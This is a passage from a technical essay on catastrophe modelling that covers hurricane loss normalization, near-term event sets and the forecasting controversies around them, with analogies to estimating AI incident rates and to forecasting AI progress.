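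More recent analyses attribute even less of the rise in losses to the weather. US thunderstorms cost insurers $51 billion in 2025, and Rosanes (2026), in *Why your carrier's storm model vintage matters at renewal*, attributes 80–90% of the long-term rise to construction costs and litigation. InsuranceNewsNet's *Severe Convective Storms Generate More Than $50B in Insured Losses* (2026) summarises an Insurance Information Institute brief that adds migration into high-risk regions to the causes, and Carrier Management (2026) points to a 20% expansion of the US housing stock this century. The cause affects the adjustment because new houses increase the number of claims, while more expensive roofs and lawsuits increase the size of each claim.

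The weather's share is small but worth including. If it accounts for 10–20% of the 8.9% annual growth, it adds 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points a year. Over 32 years, that would raise losses by between a third and three quarters.

Fitting a constant growth rate can also make a single jump look like steady growth. The insurance broker Gallagher, in *What is really driving the rising cost of storm damage*, reports that the price of asphalt for American roofs jumped in the mid-2000s and never fell back. Suppose losses are flat for five years, jump by 50% and stay flat for another five. An actuary who fits a constant growth rate to those ten years gets about 6% a year and will project continued growth, although losses have stopped rising.

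### Distributions that move

Normalization and loss trends adjust the size of past losses. An extreme-value distribution describes the largest event in each year, which often matters more to an insurer than the average, and statisticians can let it change over time. The generalised extreme value distribution gives the probability that the largest value in a year stays below x:

F(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

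The location μ sets where the distribution lies, the scale σ sets its spread, and the shape ξ sets how quickly very large values become improbable. In the stationary version all three are constant. The most common nonstationary version lets the location move in a straight line:

μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁t

Here t is the year and μ₁ is the yearly change, which the statistician estimates from the data along with the other parameters.

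A small shift in the location parameter μ has a large effect on how often rare events occur. In the simplest case, ξ approaches zero and the formula becomes exp{−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)}. If μ is 100 and σ is 20, the largest value in a year has a 1% chance of exceeding 192. If μ rises by one unit a year, after 20 years that chance is 2.7%, and the return period has fallen from 100 years to 37.

The statistician can replace the year with a covariate, a measured quantity thought to drive the change, such as sea temperature. The location is then μ₀ + μ₁z, where z is the value of the covariate. A model that uses the year assumes that the change continues at the same pace, while one that uses a covariate assumes that the covariate's relation to extreme events stays the same, and also requires a forecast of its value.

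Both versions need a long record, because each year contributes only one maximum. If a generation of AI models lasts a year, five generations provide only five maxima for estimating four parameters. Analysts can get more data by using every loss above a high threshold instead of only the largest each year, but catastrophic AI losses are too rare for that to help much.

### Restating AI incidents

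Suppose an AI service has 300 incidents in a year when it has 100 million users, and 450 two years later, when it has 300 million. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 3 incidents per million users to 1.5. Adjusting the earlier year's count to 300 million users gives 900 incidents, twice the 450 that occurred in the later year. If the service has 600 million users next year and the rate stays at 1.5, the expected number of incidents is 900.

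The number of users is a reasonable measure of exposure for AI failures, but the number of tasks is better, because people may use the service more often or for riskier work. For misuse, the number of users can be the wrong measure. If the 450 incidents are frauds against a population that has not grown, the risk to each potential victim has risen by half, however many harmless users have joined. As with the choice of counties for the Galveston storm, the growth factor has to measure the people or property exposed to the harm.

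Normalization multiplies the loss from each storm. For AI failures, more tasks usually mean more events, so the analyst should multiply the yearly rate instead and leave the loss per event unchanged. The exception is a flaw that affects every user at once. If exposure triples, a $1 million event that happens once a year on average could become three such events a year or one $3 million event a year. The average annual loss is $3 million in both cases, but a single event can cost that much only in the second.

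Adjusting past losses for reporting requires a separate factor. The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by a nonprofit, accepts alleged harms and near misses involving AI systems, and its editors group reports of the same event into one entry. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that searches news stories automatically. *AI Hacking Incidents* covers only cyberattacks. All three depend heavily on what people publish, so they will tend to miss failures that companies keep private and frauds whose victims never learn that AI was involved.

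The number of incidents in a database is roughly the exposure times the true rate times the share of incidents that people report. In the example above, the true rate per user has halved only if that share stayed the same. If the share doubled because journalists became more interested in AI, the true rate has fallen to a quarter. If the share halved because AI failures no longer seem newsworthy, the true rate has not changed.

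Analysts can estimate the share of incidents that get reported by comparing two databases, a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one database has 120 incidents, another has 100, and 40 appear in both, then the first contains 40% of the incidents in the second. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the true total is 120 / 0.4, or 300. This works only if the databases are compiled independently. If both draw on the same newspapers, they overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. Repeating the comparison each year can still show whether reporting has improved, provided that the bias stays about the same.

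Another option, borrowed from Willoughby and colleagues, is to count only incidents so large that people would have reported them in any year. This removes much of the reporting bias but leaves few events, so a change in the rate is hard to detect.

### Which number to adjust

Before adjusting a count, the analyst has to decide what to count, and software flaws show how much this choice matters. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The figures come from the security firm VulnCheck, which attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

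The number of exploited flaws is a more useful measure of danger than the number of recorded flaws or the share that attackers exploit. The number of recorded flaws has doubled while the exploited share has stayed at 1.4%, which gives about 1,400 exploited flaws for 2026, against fewer than 700 for 2025. Someone who looked only at the share could miss this increase. If AI had mostly uncovered flaws that attackers do not care about, the share should have fallen.

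The 2026 figure could still rise, because attackers may exploit a flaw months after its discovery. Better monitoring would also reveal more exploitation without any increase in attacks. The figure gives equal weight to a flaw in an obscure program and one in software that every bank uses. The best measure for estimating losses is the number of successful attacks above a stated cost, divided by the number of systems that attackers could reach. Few organisations publish either number, and an analyst who uses flaw counts instead assumes that the loss per flaw has stayed constant.

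### Where the adjustment stops working

Trend adjustment also works well for the parts of AI risk that people can count. An analyst can measure prices and count tasks directly, and can at least estimate a range for the share of losses that are reported. None of these corrections requires knowing why AI models fail or what attackers want.

Normalization assumes that the old event could happen again. The weather that produced the 1926 Miami hurricane could recur, but a trick that made a 2024 AI model reveal private data may not work on any AI model in use today. The analyst should test old incidents against current systems where possible, and reduce the rate of those that no longer succeed. This corrects for obsolete risks but not for new ones. If past AI models could not carry out an attack alone, the record contains no such attacks, and multiplying zero by a growth factor still gives zero.

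A fitted time trend is the least transferable part of the method. Suppose errors per million tasks fall from 10 to 7 during a year in which the developer repairs faults in one AI model. Extending the trend predicts about 5 for the following year. But the improvement came from repairing that model, and the trend does not account for the new faults its replacement may have or the harder tasks it may receive.

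Fitting one line through several generations does not solve this, because it treats a series of jumps as steady growth, as in the roofing example. The line's slope also depends on how often developers released new AI models and how much each one improved. If the pace of progress doubles, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest it can, the old slope is wrong even if each unit of capability adds as much risk as before. Using capability as the covariate would avoid that error, but it requires a measured relation between capability and harm. Without that relation, an analyst can use the adjusted record for the AI models now in use, but should not extend its trend past the next major release.

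## Reweighting events for the next few years

Unlike trend adjustment, which changes the losses in a record, a near-term event set changes only how often each simulated storm occurs, not the storms or their losses.

Suppose a forecaster expects 20% more weak storms and 35% more strong ones than in the three-event table used earlier. Event A's rate rises from 0.20 to 0.24, event B's from 0.05 to 0.0675 and event C's from 0.01 to 0.0135. The average annual loss rises by a third, from $1.7 million to about $2.3 million, and the chance of a loss of $10 million or more in a year rises from 5.8% to 7.8%.

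The calculation is easy, but the two percentage increases are hard to justify. RMS took them from a meeting with four scientists in October 2005.

### The Bermuda meeting

The 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons cost insurers more than $80 billion (Clark, Society of Actuaries, 2009). In 2006 the three main modelling firms, RMS, AIR and EQECAT, released near-term event sets. RMS reasoned that warmer water in the tropical Atlantic was making hurricanes more frequent and more intense (Insurance Journal, 2006).

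RMS used expert elicitation, a formal way of collecting and combining expert judgements. *Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period* (Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat) describes the method as standard for earthquakes but rare in meteorology. A neutral facilitator asks every expert the same questions and leads a discussion of their differences. RMS asked how many hurricanes to expect in the Atlantic, on the US coast and in the Caribbean over the next five years, and how long the recent high activity would last. The experts thought it would last another 10 to 15 years. They thought US landfalls would likely exceed the long-run average by about 20% for weaker hurricanes and 35% for major ones (Category 3 or higher).

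A newspaper investigation, *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010), gave a less orderly account, which *82 billion prediction* (Pielke, 2010) quotes at length. The four scientists gave four different estimates, all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. This raised the rate of major landfalls from 0.63 a year to 0.90. One of the four, Jim Elsner, said "We were just winging it", though an RMS spokeswoman told The Royal Gazette she understood that Elsner felt the investigation had exaggerated his concerns. Kerry Emanuel had come to doubt any five-year prediction of major hurricanes, while Tom Knutson would have given the same assessment again.

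Elsner had also wanted to discuss where the storms would go, because his research suggested that activity would move north towards the Carolinas. The facilitator said there was no time, and RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida. The location may have mattered as much as the total increase, since the same storm costs far more in Miami than on a thinly populated coast. By St. John's account, the new rates created an $82 billion gap between the money insurers had and the money they needed, and insurers spent five years trying to close it by raising prices and cancelling policies.

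RMS submitted its near-term rates to the Florida commission that reviews hurricane models but later withdrew them. By 2009 the commission had not accepted near-term rates from any firm.

### Choosing weights for competing forecasts

Experts can also apply their judgement by weighting competing statistical forecasts. Pielke, who took part in RMS's 2008 elicitation, wrote that a group of monkeys would have arrived at the same results.

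A simple calculation shows how that could happen. RMS researchers had published 20 statistical forecasts of landfalls, ranging from 8% below the long-run average to 43% above it. If the forecasts were evenly spread across that range and seven experts each divided their weight among them at random, the combined forecast would fall between 15% and 20% above average about 95% of the time. So when the list is long and the experts disagree, the people who choose which forecasts to include largely determine the result.

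By 2013 RMS was weighting forecasts by their past accuracy. *Uncertainty in Hurricane Frequency* (Nielsen, 2013) lists nine statistical models, one of which is the long-run average. Nielsen, an RMS director, says RMS uses so many because the theories behind them are all reasonable and all fit the data, but contradict one another.

Shift models treat the record as a series of long phases of high or low activity. *Year ahead prediction of US landfalling hurricane numbers* counts 38 landfalls from 1965 to 1994, or 1.3 a year, and 24 from 1995 to 2005, or 2.2 a year. A forecaster who gives the active phase a 10% chance of ending each year would expect an average of about 1.9 landfalls a year over the next five years.

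Sea-temperature models combine a forecast of sea temperatures with the past relation between those temperatures and hurricanes. A warm Atlantic supplies storms with energy, while a warm Pacific suppresses Atlantic hurricanes, partly by increasing wind shear, the change in wind with height that can tear a storm apart. Some of RMS's models therefore use temperatures from several oceans.

RMS built direct and indirect versions of both types. A direct model estimates landfalls from past landfalls, which are few. An indirect model forecasts the number of Atlantic hurricanes and multiplies that number by the share that reach land. *Predicting basin and landfalling hurricane numbers from sea surface temperature* gives five-year forecasts averaging 8.9 to 9.9 Atlantic hurricanes a year. If a quarter of them reach the United States, there would be 2.2 to 2.5 landfalls a year. The indirect version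 uses more data, but it is open to Pielke's objection that the extra hurricanes formed far from land. In 2013 RMS stopped assuming that the share reaching land was constant.

To set the weights, RMS had each model forecast five-year periods between 1950 and 2010 without using data from the period being forecast. The model with the best forecast for a period earned a point, and each model's weight was its share of all the points. Testing on withheld data is better than asking experts which theory they prefer, because a model cannot score well just by fitting the data used to build it.

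But those 61 years contain only 12 separate five-year periods. RMS later used 13 models. If all 13 were equally good, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would score best in three or more of the 12 periods by luck, and so receive at least a quarter of the weight. The scoring also discards information, since a model that always came a close second would receive no weight.

RMS then divided the national rate among stretches of coast, a step it calls regionalization, because warmer water changes where storms form and which way they travel. The final step, event mapping, adjusts the rates of individual simulated storms until they add up to the forecast for each region and strength. If the major hurricanes striking one region have a combined rate of 0.25 a year and the forecast is 0.30, the modeller can multiply each storm's rate by 1.2. This assumes the mix of storms within the group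 stays the same.

### Using only the warm years

AIR began with a forecast of sea temperatures for 2006 to 2010, which raised its estimate of average annual losses by 40%. In 2007 it replaced the forecast with an event set for a typical year with a warm Atlantic, and the increase fell to 16%. Users then had to decide for themselves whether the Atlantic would be warm in the coming years.

*EQECAT's North Atlantic Hurricane Near-Term Model (2010)* takes a similar approach. It keeps the simulated storms from the long-run event set but bases their rates only on 1926–1969 and 1995–2008, when the Atlantic was in a warm phase. For a portfolio representing the whole market, this raises the average annual loss by 37%, from $12.7 billion to $17.4 billion, and the 100-year loss by 20%, from $118.3 billion to $142.1 billion.

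The 100-year loss usually rises by less, in percentage terms, than the average annual loss. If every event's rate rises by 37%, the average annual loss also rises by 37%. But the new 100-year loss is the old 137-year loss, which may be only slightly larger than the old 100-year loss. An insurer that buys reinsurance against very large losses may therefore need to increase its cover by less than 37%.

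EQECAT counted 49 major landfalls in 59 warm years (0.83 a year) and 28 in 51 cool years (0.55 a year). If warmth made no difference, a split at least that uneven in favour of the warm years would occur about 5% of the time. EQECAT also calculated a damage index that ignores whether storms hit cities, and estimated a less than 2% chance that the index was unrelated to the warm and cool phases. This is reasonable evidence for some effect, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

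EQECAT's near-term loss estimates were more than 50% higher in the southeastern states but less than 20% higher in Texas, because many Gulf hurricanes form within the Gulf and depend less on the state of the Atlantic. An insurer with customers only in Texas would have overcharged them by using the national figure.

AIR and EQECAT both used roughly half of the historical years, but one found an increase of 16% and the other 37%. Even without an ocean forecast, modellers must still judge which years count as warm and how to smooth the few storms from those years along the coast.

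### How the 2006–2010 forecasts turned out

According to Pielke, RMS forecast 2.1 hurricane landfalls a year for 2006 to 2010, compared with a long-run average of 1.5. One hurricane reached the United States in 2007 and three did in 2008. None did in the other three years, even though 2010 was one of the busiest Atlantic seasons on record.

Clark uses a long-run average of 1.7 landfalls a year, which fits RMS's figures better. Raising the rate of weaker storms by 20% and of major ones by 35% from that average gives about 2.1, an increase closer to 25% than to 40%. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of four or fewer landfalls at each rate.

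| Rate | Landfalls a year | Expected in five years | Chance of four or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS forecast | 2.1 | 10.5 | 2% |
| Long-run average used by Clark | 1.7 | 8.5 | 7% |
| Long-run average used by Pielke | 1.5 | 7.5 | 13% |

A count of exactly four is about five times as likely at a rate of 1.5 a year as at 2.1, and about three times as likely at 1.7 as at 2.1. An insurer that gave RMS's rate and the long-run rate equal odds in 2006 should, by the end of 2010, have put the chance that RMS's rate was right at between one in six and one in four. The count was substantial evidence against RMS's rate, but far from enough to refute it.

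The near-term event sets look much worse when judged on losses. Clark's firm calculated that they implied insured losses over the five years of $60.4 billion for AIR, $67.2 billion for RMS and $68.2 billion for EQECAT. PropertyCasualty360, an insurance trade publication, reported actual losses of $15.2 billion.

Most of that gap came from the long-run average rather than from reweighting. Clark had derived the earlier loss estimates by applying each firm's announced increase to a long-run average of about $10 billion a year. Over five years, that average alone gives $50 billion, about $35 billion more than the actual losses. The near-term rates added another $10 billion to $18 billion.

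Rare, enormous storms account for much of the long-run average loss, as event C does in the three-event table, so losses in most short periods are below that average. In Pielke's figures, which adjust past damage to 2008 conditions, average damage is $11.3 billion a year but the median is $1.2 billion. Landfall counts are therefore a better test of the rates than losses are, though they leave out the storms' strength.

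### The critics and the vendors

Clark concluded that five years is too short a horizon for estimating hurricane losses. According to PropertyCasualty360, the firms replied that they had never predicted a particular number of storms, and RMS said its rates describe what would happen on average over many five-year periods. RMS had made the same point in a letter that Pielke (2010) reprinted in *RMS Responds to the Sarasota Herald-Tribune*.

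The reply is correct but incomplete. The count need not equal the forecast rate, and four landfalls in five years is possible at a rate of 2.1 a year, but it is improbable. It would also take many decades to accumulate "many five-year periods", and RMS issued a new forecast every year or two, so it would have replaced the method several times by then.

EQECAT pointed out that losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010 but $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010, more than the $12–13 billion that the near-term event sets implied. The 2004–2010 average is a poor test of those event sets because the 2004 and 2005 seasons were the reason the firms had raised their rates, so including them counts the same evidence twice.

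Five years of data could not confirm the near-term rates, as Clark argued, but they could not confirm the long-run rate either. As the earlier power calculation showed, a 40% rise in landfalls takes decades to detect. If nobody can tell in time which rate is right, an insurer has to weigh the cost of charging too much against the cost of running out of money. Commercial interests also complicated the debate. Pielke noted that higher rates benefited many of RMS's clients, and Clark, who had founded AIR, by then ran a competing advisory firm.

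Pielke's most useful argument is that when there are many forecasts, some will succeed by chance. A swindler sends predictions of a football result to 65,536 people, telling half that one team will win and half that the other will. The next week the swindler writes only to those who received the right answer, and splits them again. After eight weeks, 256 people have seen eight correct predictions in a row and may pay for a ninth. The same thing can happen with hurricane forecasts without any dishonesty. With 20 published forecasts ranging from −8% to +43%, one will almost certainly predict the next five years better than the long-run average does, and will therefore appear skilful.

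Pielke also found a correlation of 0.33 between the number of goals in England's FA Cup final and the damage in the following hurricane season. Years with three or more goals had 1.8 landfalls on average, compared with 1.3 in years with fewer. Unlike football, sea temperature has a physical link to hurricanes, but the example shows how easily a short record produces a convincing relation.

Pielke advised insurers to start with the historical record and treat any departure from it as a hedge, with the reason stated openly. A regulator or a board of directors can then see how much of an estimate comes from data and how much from judgement, although this does not settle which rate is right. They cannot see that split in a near-term event set, which combines the two into a single rate.

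### From 2017 to the present rates

RMS had already reduced its increase in losses to 25% in 2009, according to Bernews' *Re/Insurer Hurricane Model Questioned* (2011). Its forecast for 2017 to 2021 was the first to fall below the long-run average, by 1% for all landfalls and 6% for major hurricanes. RMS said it had combined 13 statistical models. The shift models showed a possible change to a less active phase after quiet seasons from 2012 to 2015. The sea-temperature models showed no such change because the water had stayed warm. A third group, based on the view that air pollution unlikely to return had caused the quiet 1970s and 1980s, also showed no change.

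*Impact of the 2017 North Atlantic Hurricane Season* (Sabbatelli-Goodyer, 2018) explains that the shift models pulled the combined rate down because they had scored best on past periods and so received the most weight. RMS released the forecast in April 2017. Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria struck a few months later, the first time that three storms of Category 4 or higher had hit US territory in one season.

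RMS's first near-term forecast was too high for the five years that followed. Its first below-average forecast, which was only 1% below average, turned out to be too low. There were at least eleven hurricane landfalls in that forecast period (Harvey, Irma, Florence, Michael, six in 2020 and Ida in 2021), where the long-run averages would give seven to nine. One season cannot refute a forecast so close to average, but these landfalls span several seasons.

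No major hurricane struck the United States from 2006 to 2016, the quiet spell that led to the shift models' errors. At a long-run rate of 0.63 a year, an 11-year period chosen in advance has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing none. The chance of finding such a gap somewhere in a record of more than a century is closer to 1 in 20. The second figure applies when someone looks for a change after noticing a gap.

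RMS decided not to revise its five-year forecast in 2018. It had calculated that another quiet season would keep the rate below average, but that a single major US landfall that year would be enough to remove the supposed phase change and put the rate slightly above average. Hurricane Michael made landfall in October. In the next forecast, for 2019 to 2023, the rate for major hurricanes rose only slightly, and RMS warned that changes at the end of a record are very uncertain.

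Later forecasts were higher. Waters (2021), in *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21*, reports increases in every Atlantic region for 2021 to 2025. Guy Carpenter's *Model Change Management* (2024) found that the next version's near-term rates exceeded the long-run rates in every region and for every hurricane strength. But using the near-term rates raised modelled losses by only 2% to 5%, compared with 40% in 2006. RMS, now owned by Moody's, also supplied five alternative sets of rates for users who expect more or fewer storms.

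The current release, Version 25, still offers both long-run and near-term rates, and Reinsurance News reports that the release is certified in Florida until November 2027. About 70% of Bermuda's insurers and insurance groups use a near-term view of Atlantic hurricanes, according to the *Bermuda Monetary Authority's Catastrophe Risk Modelling Report (2024)*.

Climate scientists have since improved the forecasts. Decadal prediction systems are climate models that start from the present state of the ocean and atmosphere and run several years ahead. In *Skilful predictions of multi-year US hurricane insured losses by decadal prediction systems*, Lockwood, Dunstone and colleagues use them to predict Atlantic temperatures and estimate hurricane activity from those temperatures. Their predictions of five-year average activity had a correlation of more than 0.7 with observed activity, and did better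 than assuming that recent activity would continue. In *A Decadal Climate Service for Insurance* (2023), the team also reports skill in predicting US hurricane damage.

This is better evidence than RMS had in 2006, because the method is based on physics and predicts better than a sensible simple rule. A correlation of 0.7 means the forecasts account for about half the variation in activity. But sixty years contain only 12 separate five-year averages, and a correlation of 0.7 calculated from 12 independent points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. Landfalls also remain much harder to predict than Atlantic activity. In 2025 the Atlantic had five hurricanes, four of them major, yet Carrier Management reports that none reached the United States, for the first time since 2015.

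### Forecasting the next generation of AI

The natural horizon for a near-term AI event set is one model generation. An analyst would start with incident rates under current AI models, forecast how capability, use and defences will change, and adjust each event's rate to match. The current rates take the place of the long-run hurricane average, so the analyst should follow Pielke's advice and report them separately from the adjustment.

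Like RMS's indirect method, the calculation starts with a forecast of something measurable and converts it into an event rate. Suppose forecasters expect the next generation to score 10 to 20 points higher on a capability index, and each 10 points doubles the rate of a certain attack. The rate then rises by a factor of two to four. If doubling the rate takes 20 points instead, it rises by a factor of 1.4 to 2. An error in the conversion can matter as much as an error in the capability forecast, and analysts have far less data for checking the conversion.

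Forecasters have already made measurable errors in the first step. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

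Some of the errors were very large. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That forecast was higher than most, but AI models had reached 94% by September.

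Another group did well at forecasting results on the same benchmark. *Epoch AI's How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter and followers of its social media account, made forecasts for the end of 2025.

| What they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
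| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts set the score of 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |

The largest errors were in forecasts of the quantities that most directly affect losses. Cybersecurity skill affects the hazard from misuse, and revenue is a rough measure of AI use, which affects the number of failures. An analyst who assumed use would grow in line with forecast revenue would have expected about half the right number of failures, even with a perfect estimate of errors per task. The median forecaster also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. One such event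 proves little, but Epoch AI links it to a wider tendency to underestimate how much AI would help non-experts.

Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting point. The survey gave forecasters a combined figure of $4.7 billion, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The growth they predicted, applied to the correct figure, would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion and removed about 40% of the error. Updating the baseline is easier than improving the forecast, so analysts should do it first.

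These comparisons provide less evidence than you would expect from the number of questions, which is a reason for caution about giving the most weight to whoever did best. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and that many of his forecasts fell halfway between the two. Shift models try to solve the same problem for hurricanes. Progress stayed fast, so everyone who had expected that did well on many benchmarks at once. Their success may reflect one correct judgement, and it doesn't show that they will recognise the next slowdown or acceleration.

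With so few generations scored, a forecaster can easily look skilled by luck. Suppose eight forecasters guess at random whether each new generation will arrive faster or slower than the trend. After three generations, there is a 66% chance that at least one has been right every time. Under RMS's scoring, a method that made the best forecast all three times would receive all the weight.

A more cautious rule gives every method some points before the scoring begins. With four methods and two starting points each, a method that wins all three generations ends with five of the eleven points, or 45% of the weight, and the others have 18% each. The number of starting points is a judgement, but it can be stated in advance, and it matters less as more generations are scored. Epoch AI's results support this caution. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later made different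 forecasts but scored about equally well, so their broader views gave little reason to prefer either group.

Weighting cannot correct an error that all the forecasters share, because if every forecast is too low, so is every weighted average of them. Widening the range above the highest forecast would have helped in 2025 and 2026. Shifting every forecast upwards by the last error helps only if the next error is in the same direction, and RMS's forecasts for 2006 and 2017 missed in opposite directions.

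Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that errors in expert forecasts include so many extreme values that adding more experts may not stabilise the average. Using the median avoids this problem but can understate losses. If three forecasters think the rate of an attack will multiply by 1, 1.5 and 8, the median is 1.5 and the average is 3.5. If all three are equally likely to be right, the expected loss depends on the average. It is therefore better to ask each forecaster for a range with probabilities than for a single number, and to examine the reasons behind any extreme forecast.

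AI analysts have two advantages over hurricane modellers. First, they can often predict a new release better than anyone can predict the end of a warm phase, so they can split a policy year at the expected release date. If an attack has a rate of 0.05 a year now and an expected rate of 0.15 after a release four months into the policy, the average rate for the year is about 0.12. Second, they can test forecasts of common incidents, such as frauds and small failures, within weeks. This lets them build a track record much faster than hurricane forecasters can, although that record is only indirect evidence about catastrophes.

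AIR's change of method in 2007 suggests a way to keep the weakest forecast, that of AI progress, out of the event set. A modeller can publish rates for several stated levels of capability instead of one set that depends on that forecast. Users can then apply their own forecasts, and nobody has to rebuild the event set when progress is faster or slower than expected.

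## Simulating losses under a stated climate

A near-term event set combines a climate forecast with an estimate of how hurricanes respond to the climate. Conditioned simulation separates the two, as the warm-year event sets from AIR and EQECAT did in a simple way. Users who disagree about the forecast can choose different values for the climate driver, such as sea temperature or global warming, but they all rely on the same estimate of how losses depend on that driver.

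### Sorting the record by El Niño

The easiest way to estimate that relation is to sort past years by the state of the driver. El Niño, the warm phase of the central and eastern Pacific, suppresses Atlantic hurricanes; La Niña is the cool phase. Pielke and Landsea (1999) compared US hurricane damage in the two phases from 1925 to 1997, after adjusting all losses to 1997 conditions.

In the 22 El Niño years, 58 tropical storms and hurricanes reached the United States, compared with 82 in the 22 La Niña years. The average storm caused $800 million of damage in El Niño years and $1.6 billion in La Niña years. Average annual damage was therefore about $2.1 billion in El Niño years and $6.0 billion in La Niña years. Most of that difference comes from the damage per storm, although average wind speeds at landfall were only about 19% higher in La Niña years.

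Damage reached $1 billion in 32% of El Niño years, 48% of neutral years and 77% of La Niña years. A gap as wide as the one between El Niño and La Niña years would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But Pielke and Landsea found no clear relation for years with more than $10 billion of damage. Hurricanes Betsy (1965) and Agnes (1972) each caused more than $10 billion in adjusted damage, and both struck in El Niño years.

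The averages are unreliable for the same reason. Average damage over all 73 years was $5.2 billion, which implies that neutral years averaged about $7 billion, more than La Niña years. Three of the five costliest storms happened to fall in neutral years. Sorting the record therefore works for moderately large losses but not for very large ones, because there are too few of them.

### One variable behind every rate

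Stephenson and colleagues turn their idea of a shared background condition into a formula for a whole event set. Each event's yearly rate λ depends on the same variable Z, such as the state of the Pacific:

log λ = b₀ + b₁Z

Here b₀ sets the general level of the rate and b₁ sets how strongly the rate responds to Z. The logarithm keeps the rate positive and makes each extra unit of Z multiply it by the same factor, e^b₁. *Climate-Conditioned Cascade Modeling for Multi-Peril Reinsurance* (2026) uses this form with global warming as Z. Its yearly event rate is 1.50 × e^(0.12ΔT), where ΔT is the warming in °C, so each degree raises the rate by about 13%, and at 2°C it is 1.91 events a year.

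If the modeller knows Z or wants to state it, the rates can be calculated directly from the formula. Otherwise, the modeller draws a new Z for each simulated year, calculates every event's rate from it and then draws the year's events. Suppose Z is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and b₁ is 0.5. To keep the average rate of event C (the $100 million loss in the three-event table) at 0.01, b₀ must equal log 0.01 − b₁²/2. The rate is then 0.0088 when Z is 0 and 0.024 when Z is 2. Z exceeds 2 in about one year in 44.

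Bad years cluster because the same Z raises or lowers all the rates together. Suppose a coast has two storms a year on average. If the rate is constant, the chance of six or more storms in a year is 1.7%. If half of all years have a rate of 1 and the other half a rate of 3, the average is still two, but the chance of six or more rises to 4.2%. The chance of a year with no storms also rises, from 14% to 21%.

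The effect of clustering on yearly losses depends on whether the largest events cluster as much as the small ones. Stephenson and colleagues tested this on their artificial event set for European windstorms, simulating 100,000 years under each of five assumptions. Average yearly losses were the same in all five. In the four versions with a varying Z, the variance of the yearly number of events was about 30% above its mean, whereas the two are equal in a Poisson distribution.

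| How the rates vary | Change in the 200-year total loss | Change in the average loss in years worse than that |
|---|---|---|
| All rates rise and fall in the same proportion, with two possible states | +1.4% | +3% |
| The same, with a continuous range of states | +1.3% | +3% |
| Rare, large events cluster as much as small ones, with two possible states | +17.1% | +19% |
| The same, with a continuous range of states | +32.9% | +50% |

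(The changes are relative to constant rates.)

When all the rates move in proportion, very large storms hardly cluster, because a second one is unlikely even in a bad year. Making them cluster as much as small storms requires far larger swings in their rates. For storms so large that together they occur once a century on average, the yearly count has a variance 30% above its mean only if the rate has a standard deviation of about 0.055, more than five times its average of 0.01. The rate would be close to zero in most years and very high in a few. The widest swing a coin toss can produce around that average is between 0 and 0.02, which helps explain why the two-state version has the smaller effect.

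Stephenson and colleagues review studies that found more clustering among the most intense European windstorms, which favours the last two rows of the table. But they say modellers need more reliable ways to measure how clustering changes with intensity. An insurer's estimate of its 200-year loss could therefore differ by a third depending on an assumption that the record can hardly test.

Some insurers now adjust the clustering of simulated hurricanes separately from their frequency, intensity and location. *Reconditioning a North Atlantic Hurricane View of Risk to a Chosen Present-Day* (Webber, 2024) describes how Brit Insurance changes these four properties one at a time. Adding clustering changed the relation between the largest loss in a year and the total loss for that year, which matters to a reinsurer whose contracts cover only one of them.

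### Building storms from the ocean and atmosphere

A modeller can also use the driver to generate storms. In *Recalibrating Risk*, Liu, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) do this for Atlantic hurricanes at 1.2°C of global warming, which they treat as close to the present, and at 2°C. Several of the team work at the investment firm Schroders Capital or the university ETH Zurich.

The modellers start with maps of two quantities for 1980 to 2025. A genesis index measures how favourable conditions are for storms to form, and potential intensity is the highest wind speed that the ocean and atmosphere could support at a place. For each place and month, they fit a straight line relating each quantity to global warming, then shift every past year along that line to the stated warming. If the line gives a potential intensity of 70 metres per second for 1990 and 74 for 2°C of warming, they add 4 metres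 per second to the 1990 value. This changes the trend but preserves the differences between one year and the next.

The simulation then has four steps.

1. The number of storms in a season comes from a Poisson distribution. Its rate is the genesis index, summed over the tropical Atlantic from June to November and multiplied by a constant that matches it to past storm counts.
2. Each storm gets a location for its peak strength, drawn from a map of past storms. There are separate maps for El Niño, La Niña and neutral years.
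3. The potential intensity at that location, multiplied by a ratio drawn from past storms, gives the storm's peak wind speed.
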